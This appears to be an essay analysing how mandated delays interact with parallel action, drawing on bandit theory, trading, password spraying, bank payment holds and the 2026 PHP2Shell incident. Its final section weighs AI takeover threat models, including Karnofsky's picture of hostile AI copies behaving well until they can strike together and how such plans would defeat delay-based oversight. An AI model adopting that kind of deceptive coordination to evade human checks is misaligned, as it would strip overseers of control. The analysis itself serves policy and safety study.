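In general, *p* questions a day cut the list to 1/(*p* + 1) of its length each day, so the number of days is about log *n* / log *p* for a list of *n* records. *Sorting in PRAM, Parallel Comparison Model and Parallel External Memory Model* (2026) uses this rule as a building block for sorting with many processors. For a million records, it gives these options:

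| Days | Questions a day | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

Asking questions in parallel is wasteful, because only two of the first day's 999 answers matter, the ones on either side of her record. But the first savings in time need few extra questions. Going from 20 days to ten takes ten more, while going from two days to one takes nearly a million more.

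A uniform delay increases the advantage of taking many actions at once, in absolute terms. If answers took a quarter of a second, the person who asks one question at a time would finish in five seconds and the one who asks 999 at a time would finish in half a second, a lead of 4.5 seconds. If answers took a day, they would finish in 20 days and two days, a lead of 18 days.

How much a delay slows a search depends on how much each answer helps in choosing the next question. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) studies the number of questions needed in a fixed number of rounds, for both sorted and unsorted lists. In an unsorted list of a million records, each answer rules out only the record it is about. Asking every question on one day takes 999,999 questions. Splitting them over two days takes about 750,000 on average, because half the time the record turns up on the first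 day, and asking one at a time takes about 500,000. Waiting for answers therefore saves at most about half the questions in an unsorted list, whereas in a sorted list it cuts them from a million to 20.

### How few rounds of feedback are enough?

Learning by trial and error usually needs some feedback between trials. Statisticians study how much is needed using the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In the medical version, a doctor has two treatments and many patients, and doesn't know which treatment is better. She learns by trying both, so some patients get the worse one. Regret is the expected total loss compared with giving everyone the better treatment.

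A doctor comparing two treatments could adjust after every patient if each outcome appeared immediately. When outcomes take months, she has to treat patients in batches and can adjust only between them. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) works out how few batches she needs. In its method, she gives each treatment to half of the first batch. If one is clearly better, all the remaining patients get it. If not, she splits the next batch in the same way. If neither has been chosen by the last batch, everyone in it gets the treatment with the better average so far, because no later patients could benefit from another comparison.

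Leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors, the regret in the worst case with *T* patients and *M* batches is *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)). For a million patients:

| Batches | Power of *T* | Order of the worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Treating patients in five batches, and adjusting only between batches, comes close to adjusting after every patient. The number of batches needed to match patient-by-patient adjustment grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of patients. By the paper's formula, a million patients require about four batches and a trillion about five.

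The batches have to start small and grow. For three batches and a million patients, the formula suggests about 2,700 patients, then about 136,000, then everybody else. If one treatment is much worse, the doctor finds out from the first batch, when few patients have received it. If the two are nearly equal, she needs the larger second batch to tell them apart, but then giving a patient the worse one does little harm. Equal batches do badly, because with five of them 100,000 people would receive the worse treatment before she learned anything. A mandated delay doesn't stop her from growing the batches this way, since it sets how long she waits for results, not how many patients she treats in the meantime.

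In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed outcomes, Perchet and colleagues found that five batches of increasing size had lower regret than UCB2, an established method that needed about 50 batches. UCB2 did better in most of their other comparisons. But in a real study they considered, which measured outcomes six months after treatment, their batch sizes would take 18 months, while UCB2 could need up to 56 batches, or 28 years.

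Their results cover two treatments. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended them to any number of options and proved that no method can match the best worst-case regret with substantially fewer batches. They also found that choosing each batch's size as results come in is almost no better than fixing all the sizes beforehand.

Under a stricter standard, a method must do nearly as well as possible on each particular problem, including easy ones where a learner with immediate feedback would lose very little. Meeting this standard takes more rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose regret with *B* batches is about *T*^(1/*B*) times the ideal. For a million trials, that factor is 100 with three batches, ten with six and less than three with 14. If each round of results takes a day, 14 batches take two weeks, whereas running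 the trials one at a time would take a million days.

The result is similar when the best treatment varies from patient to patient. Batch sizes then depend on how clearly the treatments differ, a number the doctor may not know. According to *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), not knowing it worsens her results when she has very few batches, but not once she has more than about log log *T*.

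Sometimes the aim is only to find the best option, regardless of losses during the trials. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs three batches on average when the allowed chance of error is very small. In one simulation with an allowed error of one in ten billion, the standard method, which adjusts after every trial, took about 1,750 trials and as many rounds of feedback. The three-batch method took about 6,360 trials. With a one-day delay, the standard method would take nearly five years and the three-batch method three days. A party that can run 3.6 times as many trials can avoid almost all of the delay.

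All these methods rely on the learner keeping good records. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of batches must grow in proportion to the number of options divided by the learner's memory. Only what the learner remembers carries over between batches, so with little memory it can either test everything and forget the details or test a few options at a time. A learner with 1,000 options and very little memory would need hundreds of batches or more. This limit doesn't apply to a learner that can store its results in a notebook or database.

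These results also assume that the options don't change or react. A medicine doesn't work differently because a doctor is testing it, but an opponent may notice the tests and respond between rounds.

### When each answer names the next question

Suppose a treasure hunt passes through ten buildings with 1,000 lockers each. The searcher starts with the number of one locker in the first building. The slip inside it gives the number of the right locker in the second building, and so on. She can open as many lockers as she likes each day, but she learns what is in them only the next day. If she follows the trail, she opens one locker a day for ten days.

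To finish in nine days, she has to open all 1,000 lockers in one building before she knows which she needs. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, proved that she has no cheaper way to save a day. With *k* buildings, *m* lockers in each and *d* days, the searcher needs exactly (*k* − *d*) × *m* + *d* lockers in the worst case:

| Days | Lockers she must open |
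|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1,009 |
| 5 | 5,005 |
| 1 | 9,001 |

Each day saved costs 999 extra lockers. In the sorted list, by contrast, the first ten days saved cost one extra question each.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who decides what is in each locker as the searcher opens it. He puts a locker's own number in it unless it is the next one on the trail. In that one, he puts the number of a locker she hasn't opened, in the nearest later building that still has one. The trail therefore gets past only one building a day, unless she has opened every locker in the buildings it skips. He can't put the same number in every locker that isn't next on the trail, because a searcher who opened a whole building would then know where the trail leaves it without knowing where it enters, and she could open one fewer locker. Huseynzade checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical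 arguments.

The formula describes a searcher who must be right every time. A searcher who can guess which lockers are likely could open only those and save a day whenever she guesses correctly. But if each slip gave one of a trillion possible numbers, she could neither open every possible locker nor guess the right one. Working ahead is also impossible if the next question doesn't exist until the last answer arrives, as when a negotiator has to hear a counteroffer before replying to it. Under a one-day delay, ten such steps take ten days, however many actions a party can take at once.

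When two people each hold half of the clues to a trail, they have to exchange messages to follow it. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) reviews how much they must send if they use one message fewer than the trail has steps. For a trail of ten steps through a million possible positions, ten messages of 20 bits are enough. With nine messages, they need on the order of 100,000 bits in total, about 500 times as many, even if they are allowed occasional errors. A delay on messages therefore slows a long exchange between two parties who each know something the other needs, unless they send each other nearly everything they know.

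### Sending the same order many times

A random delay gives a party another reason to take many actions at once. If two traders react equally fast and each sends one order, each wins half the time. If one of them sends *n* copies, the exchange has *n* + 1 orders, each equally likely to draw the shortest wait, so she wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). She wins 67% of the time with two copies and 91% with ten.

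Copies can also make up for slower reactions. Suppose the wait can be anything up to one second, and the faster side has its usual lead of 240 milliseconds. With one order each, the formula for random delays gives the faster side a 71% chance of winning. Copies change its chance as follows:

| Copies from the faster side | Copies from the slower side | Faster side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 71% |
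| 1 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 97% |

Each side does better with ten copies than with one, whatever its opponent does, so both will probably send ten. That leaves the slower side with a 3% chance of winning, much worse than if neither had copied. The shortest of ten waits averages about 90 milliseconds, compared with 500 for a single wait, so the two sides' shortest waits rarely differ by enough to overcome a 240-millisecond lead.

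Mavroudis and Melton report that a large US futures exchange found traders sending orders in triplicate. The exchange imposed no random delay, but it let each trader connect through three gateways, the computers that receive incoming orders. Traders sent a copy through each in the hope that one was less busy. Ordinary variation in a network works like a small random delay, and traders can overcome both by sending copies.

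The remedy is to give one chance to each party rather than to each order. Mavroudis and Melton's design, Libra, groups the orders in a batch by owner and then shuffles the owners, so extra copies don't improve anyone's odds. A firm could still enter through several companies it controls. The operator of the currency exchange where Libra ran already had to check its customers' identities, and it used that information to treat companies with the same owner as one participant.

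Batch auctions that share out a limited supply in proportion to order size have a similar weakness, because a trader can ask for more than she wants. Suppose 100 shares are available at the auction price and two traders each want all of them. If both ask for 100, each gets 50. If one asks for 900 instead, she gets 90. But she risks ending up with 900 shares if more sellers appear than she expected.

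### Guessing across many accounts

Websites often slow down password guessing by locking an account for a time after a wrong guess. If a site locks an account for a day after each mistake, someone with a list of 1,000 likely passwords may need up to 1,000 days to get into one particular account.

An attacker who doesn't care which account he gets into can try one very common password on 10,000 accounts on the same day. If one user in 500 has that password, about 20 accounts open. A lock on repeated guesses hardly slows him, because he guesses only once per account. Each of the other accounts shows one failed login, which looks like a typing mistake. Security specialists call this password spraying.

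Parallel questions helped in the search of the sorted list by narrowing the range faster, but here they help because any account will do. Parallel attempts also help a thief who needs only one unlocked door on a street, or a swindler who needs only one person to believe a letter.

A site can notice spraying by counting failed logins across all its accounts and looking for a jump, such as from 300 a day to 10,000. Stopping the guesser without locking out everyone else is harder, because a cap on total attempts works only if the site can tell which attempts come from the same party, and a guesser can spread them over many network addresses as well as many accounts. A site can avoid this problem by making each guess less useful, for instance by refusing the most common passwords or asking for a code from the user's phone.

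### Arriving everywhere together

Parallel actions can also deny an opponent the chance to react. Around 2009, traders at the Royal Bank of Canada in New York noticed that when they tried to buy all the shares on offer at several exchanges, they got the shares at the nearest exchange, but many of the shares at the other exchanges disappeared. Their orders took about two milliseconds to reach the nearest exchange and about four to reach the farthest. Fast traders saw the first purchase and got to the other exchanges before the rest of the order did.

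The bank responded with a program called Thor, which sent the orders at slightly different times so that they all arrived together. Thor didn't make the bank any faster, and orders to the nearest exchange took longer than before, but the fast traders no longer had a first purchase to react to. Brad Katsuyama, who led the team, later co-founded IEX.

A fixed delay wouldn't interfere with this method. If one exchange adds 350 microseconds and the others don't, the program can send that exchange's order 350 microseconds earlier. A random delay is a greater problem. If ten orders each wait a random time of up to ten seconds, the first and the last take effect about eight seconds apart on average, which gives opponents time to see what is happening. This may have contributed to the wider spreads that Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found on TSX Alpha.

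Random delays therefore help a party that sends many copies of one order to one place, but hurt a party that needs different orders to arrive at different places at the same moment.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 shows what simultaneous arrival can achieve after a long wait. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the operation took a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning. Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. Near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

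Ukraine says it used 117 drones. They struck four bases, from the Arctic to eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth base failed. Ukraine's security service said the drones hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those.

If Ukraine had attacked one base at a time, Russia would have known after the first attack to protect the others. It could have moved its bombers or told guards to search lorries, and either would have taken far less than a day. Ukraine attacked the bases at the same time, which left Russia no time to use what it learned at one base to protect another.

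The long journey across Russia did not weaken the attack, because none of the lorries had to act until all were ready. If Russia had held every lorry at a checkpoint for a week, Ukraine could have sent them a week earlier. Even random delays would have done little, since the first lorries to arrive could have waited near their targets for the others. A random delay disrupts a simultaneous attack only if it applies to the last step, after the signal to begin.

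## When can the slower side use the extra time?

Most delays protect the slower side only if it acts during the extra time. Holding Ukraine's lorries at a checkpoint for a week would have protected the Russian airbases only if a guard had looked under the cabin roofs, where the drones were hidden. Even the one-sided delays on exchanges help a market maker only because she, or the exchange's software, withdraws a stale price before the delay ends.

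A review window is therefore useful under these conditions:

1. The slower side can see the pending action in enough detail to judge it.
2. Somebody is watching while the action waits.
3. The watcher can understand the action before the wait ends.
4. The watcher has the power to stop it.
5. If nobody responds, the action does not go ahead.

Beanstalk's users had 24 hours to review the attacker's proposal, but it referred to a program that nobody could read yet, and it could still pass if they did nothing.

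Thieves can also choose a time when nobody is watching. On a Thursday evening in February 2016, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend, thieves who had broken into the computers of the country's central bank sent orders to move nearly $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By the time staff in Dhaka discovered the theft, it was the weekend in New York. On Monday the banks in Manila, where $81 million had gone, were closed for the Lunar New Year, and by the end of Tuesday the thieves had emptied the accounts there. A mandatory 24-hour wait starting that Thursday evening would have run out while the Dhaka office was closed, but a wait counted in working days would have given the staff a chance to stop the transfers.

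The last condition determines who is harmed when one of the others fails. Suppose each of the first four holds nine times in ten, independently of the rest. If silence means approval, all four must hold to stop a harmful action, which happens 66% of the time. If silence means refusal, the same failures delay honest actions instead, and a harmful one gets through only when somebody approves it by mistake. At Drift, for example, any change needed two members' signatures, and the attackers got them, probably by deceit.

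### How many actions can people check?

Suppose a reviewer can check 30 actions an hour. Reviewers working in shifts, with one on duty at all times, can check 720 actions during a 24-hour delay. If 10,000 actions are pending, that is about 7% of them.

A longer window helps if the 10,000 actions are a single batch. If another 10,000 arrive every day, it doesn't help at all, because the number waiting grows as fast as the number of checks:

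| Review window | Share checked, one batch of 10,000 | Share checked, 10,000 arriving every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 7% |
| 7 days | 50% | 7% |
| 14 days | 100% | 7% |

Checking everything in a steady stream takes 14 people on duty at all times, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts, whether the window is a day or a year.

If unexamined actions go through, a single harmful action hidden among the 10,000 has a 93% chance of taking effect, so the delay has mostly failed. If reviewers hold actions until they can examine them, the backlog grows by 9,280 a day, and after a week a legitimate user who submits a new action has to wait 90 days. If unexamined actions expire instead, 93% of honest users are refused regardless of what they asked for.

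Random checks work better against a party that needs many actions to succeed. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 actions belong to one scheme, and finding any one of them lets the reviewers cancel the rest before they take effect. The chance of finding at least one is about 98%. But the reviewers have to be able to tell which actions belong together. A total cap is hard to enforce for the same reason when one party uses many accounts.

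Software can also choose which actions people review. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the honest ones. Reviewers then get nine harmful actions and about 500 honest ones, which is within their capacity. One harmful action gets through, and about 500 honest users wait for a check.

An opponent who knows about the filter can flood it with harmless actions designed to look suspicious. If the faster side submits another 10,000 of these, the reviewers can check only about 7% of the flagged actions, and on average they find fewer than one of the nine. Limiting how many actions one party may have pending would help, again provided that the reviewers can tell the parties apart.

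Reports can swamp a review team even without hostile intent. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, relies on a small team of volunteers and paid developers to handle reports of security flaws. No report gets a verdict until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and dealt with over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier one or described a problem the team couldn't reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research. AI tools also help the team group and validate reports, but a person still makes every decision.

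Two minutes may be enough to spot an odd payment, but reviewing code can take much longer. The team's eventual repair to PHP ran to more than 10,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful reading, one person would need more than 33 hours to read it once, so a 24-hour window would end before they finished.

### Chess at different speeds

Chess games from the 1990s give a rough measure of how much extra time helps the slower thinker, because people and computers of similar strength played each other at several speeds. In July 1998 Viswanathan Anand, later the world champion, played eight games against Rebel 10, a program running on an ordinary computer. A win counted one point and a draw half a point.

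| Time for each player | Games | Rebel | Anand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1½ | ½ |
| 2 hours for the first 40 moves | 2 | ½ | 1½ |

Two slow games are weak evidence, but the results of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, followed a similar pattern. In May 1994 the program Fritz 3 tied with him for first place in a tournament of five-minute games in Munich, though he won the play-off 4–1. That August, ChessGenius knocked him out of a London tournament with 25 minutes a player, by 1½ to ½. No computer beat a reigning champion in a slow tournament game until February 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov. He won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with purpose-built chips, far more powerful than the machines that had beaten him in fast games, so the gap between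 fast and slow play was larger than the dates suggest.

Both sides gained from the extra time in the slow games, but the person gained more. Rebel got about 14 times as long for 40 moves as in the fastest games, but this let it look only one or two moves further ahead, counting each side's move separately, because each additional move multiplied the calculation by perhaps four to six. A strong player with two hours can avoid the oversights that lose five-minute games and make plans that extend further ahead than the program can calculate.

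Extra thinking time stopped being enough for human chess players as programs improved. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 at slow speeds, and today a human playing without help would lose however much time they had. Extra time can still help someone who uses it to bring in tools. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½. Around the same time it lost both games of a correspondence match to Arno Nickel, who had days for each move and could consult other chess programs.

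A chess clock is a fair model of how a longer wait between moves affects two sides that both keep thinking, though it isn't a mandated delay, since nobody forces a player to wait before a move takes effect. How much the slower side gains depends on how far behind it starts and what resources it has.

### Holding suspicious payments

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next working day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since October 30 of that year, a bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth working day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is defrauding the customer. It must have those grounds by the end of the first working day. The bank must tell the customer about the hold and cover any interest or charges that it causes. It can use the extra time only to determine whether to pay.

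The rule deals with the capacity problem by holding only suspicious payments. Honest customers mostly notice nothing, but a fraudulent payment that raises no suspicion still goes through without delay.

Fraud totals show little sign so far that the power has reduced fraud. The trade body UK Finance counted £450.7 million lost in 2024 to scams in which victims made the payment themselves, 2% less than in 2023. In the first half of 2025, losses were about £258 million, up 12% on the first half of 2024, although the number of cases fell by 8%. These figures can't isolate the effect of the holds, because three weeks before the holds began, a different rule started requiring banks to reimburse most victims of such scams, which also gave banks a reason to stop more payments. The totals also don't show how many payments banks held, or what would have happened without the holds.

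Fraudsters who expect a hold tell their victims what to say when the bank calls, often that the money is for building work or a family member. Sometimes they also tell victims that the bank's own staff are in on the crime. The bank can then see the payment, have someone review it for several days and refuse it, but the customer, the one witness who could explain it, is lying for the fraudster. Singapore responded by giving its police the power to step in. Since July 2025 they have been able to restrict a person's bank account for 30 days at a time when they believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer and won't be talked out of it.

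A hold can create a new kind of fraud if the sender is able to cancel during it. In December 2016, China's central bank delayed most cash machine transfers to other people's accounts by 24 hours and let the sender cancel in the meantime, so that a victim who realized the mistake that evening could get the money back. Police soon warned people about thieves who asked a stranger for cash, made a transfer in return while the stranger watched, and cancelled it afterwards.

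### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, the operators of a large share of the world's websites had to race attackers to repair two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP team had already had a long time to deal with part of the problem, but it had no way of reaching a decision. A developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP Foundation writes that the team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, because each candidate had serious drawbacks. Few people knew that part of the software well enough to help, and nobody yet knew a way to exploit the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

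On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI each reported a way to take over servers through the flaw, and the repair became the Foundation's top priority. The people involved kept it secret for about ten weeks. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a repair that touched about 200 files. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the plan was to get the repair to the largest hosting companies before publishing it on October 21. Publishing a repair shows attackers where to look, so this gave the defenders of many sites a head start.

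The secrecy broke down the day before, at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. According to Pearlman, Calif then mistakenly posted a video of its own working attack. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that a third company, Chainguard, had published software containing the repair early. Somebody may have known even sooner, since *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17.

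The official repair was due at 14:00 UTC on October 21, and until then operators had to find other ways to gain time. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking requests that looked like the attack at 03:02 UTC (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). British, EU and American agencies advised organizations that couldn't repair their systems immediately to consider taking them offline. Hundreds of websites went offline (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*), including those of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity center (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The Wikimedia Foundation closed some of its systems until it could repair them safely, and some readers couldn't reach parts of Wikipedia. EconoTimes'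 *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) puts the end of the emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC on October 22, ten and a half hours after the repair was due.

A site that goes offline blocks every request, legitimate or malicious, until someone has had time to secure it. Cloudflare's filter blocked only requests that matched known attack patterns, so it disrupted users much less but could miss an attack in an unfamiliar form.

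InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who, even with a patch available, spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked.

Attackers tried the flaws widely but rarely succeeded. Amazon saw several apparently separate groups try its decoys in the early hours of October 21, but couldn't say whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real server. The security firm OffSeq counted attempts from nine addresses over 48 hours, on decoys that nobody could take over (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). The first confirmed success that Tsai records was on a decoy run by Adel Karimi, head of detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, in evidence dated October 24. According to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), the security firm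 GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by October 29.

The most serious known breaches were of firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of an organization's network. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reconstructs a campaign, apparently Chinese, from files the attackers left behind. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets and took control of 25 (Greig counts 24). On most of these they only left themselves a way back in, but from two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, they went further into the network. Most of the break-ins happened on October 23 and 24, after PHP had published its repair. That repair didn't necessarily help firewall owners, who usually have to wait for the manufacturer to build it into an update. Dream dates the first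 preparations to October 8, so these attackers apparently used the weeks of secrecy too.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by October 30 attackers had taken over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks but no sites running WordPress, a popular publishing system written in PHP. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable.

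Whittaker credits both the coordinated release and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer, argues in *I want my Wednesday back* that the emergency took a day of operators' time for little reason. An attack had to match the exact software on its target, and normal traffic on a busy site kept disrupting it, so breaking into one could take days of conspicuous attempts. Luitjes published this on October 23, as the firewall break-ins were beginning, but his argument was about busy websites, and nothing since has contradicted it.

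The large sites that closed for a few hours were therefore probably among the hardest to attack, and nobody can tell how many break-ins, if any, the closures prevented. Their operators couldn't have known this on the morning of October 21, when early leaks listed the flaws at the maximum severity score and working attacks were already circulating. Closing for half a day was reasonable because they had a definite use for the time. Many smaller operators still haven't installed the repair, and Whittaker expects the work to continue for some time.

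## What would slowing its interfaces do to a fast AI?

An AI system in a data center can affect the rest of the world only through interfaces that others run, such as exchanges, banks, websites and laboratories. Proposals to slow those interfaces respond to claims about how fast and numerous AI systems could become, and the best-known claims differ in which advantage they rely on.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster. gapomochi's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his estimate that a mind running a million times as fast as a brain could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right, since eight hours times a million is 913 years. Such a mind would react quickly, but its main advantage would be planning in advance. A one-day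 delay would give it the equivalent of more than 2,700 years of human thinking to plan its next move.

A collective superintelligence relies on parallel action. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that it does best on tasks that split into parts. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together find it only a little sooner than one person would. The guide also observes that large organizations often act on plans they made long before. For example, a shop assistant can stop a thief immediately because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier.

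In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses who take ten mental steps for each one of ours. This picture includes all three advantages. Amodei also says that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the copies use, may limit them. A mandated delay would lengthen that response time.

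In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being faster or cleverer than people. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. His argument relies mainly on parallel action, but also on planning, because he imagines hostile copies behaving well until they can all move together. A delay on every action would do little against such a plan, just as a week at a checkpoint wouldn't have stopped Ukraine's lorries.

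### How fast and how many are they now?

AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) estimates that a model has to produce about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which it converts to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or just over eight a second.

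The fastest services now run about 100 times as fast as human thought. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that its model GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, roughly seven times the pace of human thought. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on specialized chips. That was 23 times the median for companies offering the same model, which implies a median of about 43 tokens a second.

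Tokens overstate the advantage on real work, because models often need many more of them than a person would. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took a person an hour. If a newer model needs as many, the time it spends writing is:

| Speed | Task needing 100,000 tokens | Task needing 1,000,000 tokens |
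|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens a second | 31 minutes | 5 hours |
| 750 tokens a second | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |

At the standard speed, the model is between a fifth as fast and twice as fast as the person. At the top speed, it is 3 to 27 times as fast, not counting time spent waiting for other software.

Estimates of the number of AI workers are much rougher. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had enough chips in 2025 to run the equivalent of about seven million human workers on the tasks its models could do, with a plausible range from 400,000 to 300 million. It assumed OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* put the total at 1.7 million by the end of that year, after OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power two years running. With another fourfold increase in 2026, the same calculation would give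 about 43 million workers, close to Amodei's 50 million.

These workers serve around a billion users who want different things, though, so they aren't all working for the same side. A mandated delay would affect most of them as it affects any other customer. The argument from numbers holds only if one party, whether a company, a thief or the AI itself, directs a large share of the copies toward one purpose.

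Working together also takes time. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a system that coordinates up to 300 copies of a model on one task, taking more than 4,000 actions. It finishes about 4.5 times as fast as a single copy. If all 300 were busy whenever the work allowed, that speed-up would mean about 22% of the work had to happen in sequence, and adding more copies would hardly help. The system may instead use fewer than 300 copies on a typical task, or lose time coordinating them. By the bound on work and span, a delay on every action would lengthen the sequential part of such a task and barely lengthen the rest.

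### What happens at each interface?

How much a delay slows a chain of dependent steps depends on how long each step already takes. If a step takes time *t* and the rule adds *D*, the chain takes (*t* + *D*) / *t* times as long. These are rough, illustrative times for a single step, and the effect of adding one day to each:

| Interface | One step now | Slowdown from a one-day delay | What mostly decides the outcome |
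|---|---|---|---|
| Stock order | 1 millisecond | 86 million times | Reaction |
| Instant payment | 10 seconds | 8,600 times | Dependent steps, parallel action |
| Request to a website | 1 second | 86,000 times | Parallel action |
| Software update | 1 hour | 25 times | Planning in advance |
| Public consultation | 60 days | 2% | Parallel action |
| Cell experiment | 14 days | 7% | Dependent steps |
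| Building a factory | 2 years | 0.1% | Dependent steps |

On a stock exchange, the outcome of a race depends on reaction speed, and the form of the delay matters more than its length. The other interfaces differ from one another more than they appear to.

A thief who steals money through instant payments usually moves it through several accounts before the victim notices. The thief can choose the accounts in advance, but can't send the money on until it arrives. Five transfers in a row take under a minute at ten seconds each, but five days if each is delayed by a day, which gives the victim time to call the bank. A delay therefore hinders moving stolen money much more than it hinders the fraud itself, since a machine can deceive 10,000 victims at once and wait a day for all their payments together.

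With software updates, the attacker's preparation usually matters most. In September 2025 somebody took over the account of a developer and inserted malicious code into 18 widely used packages on npm, a library of JavaScript programs. Other developers noticed within about two hours. A rule that nobody installs a release until it is a day old would have defeated that attack, and some installation tools have since offered such a setting. (It works only if somebody looks at new releases sooner, which is easier to arrange when some people use them at once.)

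The person who put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems, spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust before releasing the altered version in February 2024. No one noticed the backdoor for five weeks, until a Microsoft engineer looked into why his logins were taking half a second too long. A one-day or one-week wait would not have caught it. An AI that could keep up hundreds of such relationships at once would have the advantages of both planning and numbers, and waiting rules would barely reduce either.

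Official procedures often have long waits already, so an additional delay changes little. In 2017 the US communications regulator, the FCC, allowed months for public comments on its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million using software that made up names and addresses, and the broadband industry had paid for another 8.5 million. Although the waiting period gave the regulator time to read the comments, it also gave people with software time to send more.

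Laboratory work has its own delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that biologists must repeat experiments a minimum number of times, and that how long each one takes depends on the cells and animals involved. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but doubts that it could fit 100 years into one. He expects most of the gain to come from parallel work, since he thinks many of the important discoveries don't depend on one another.

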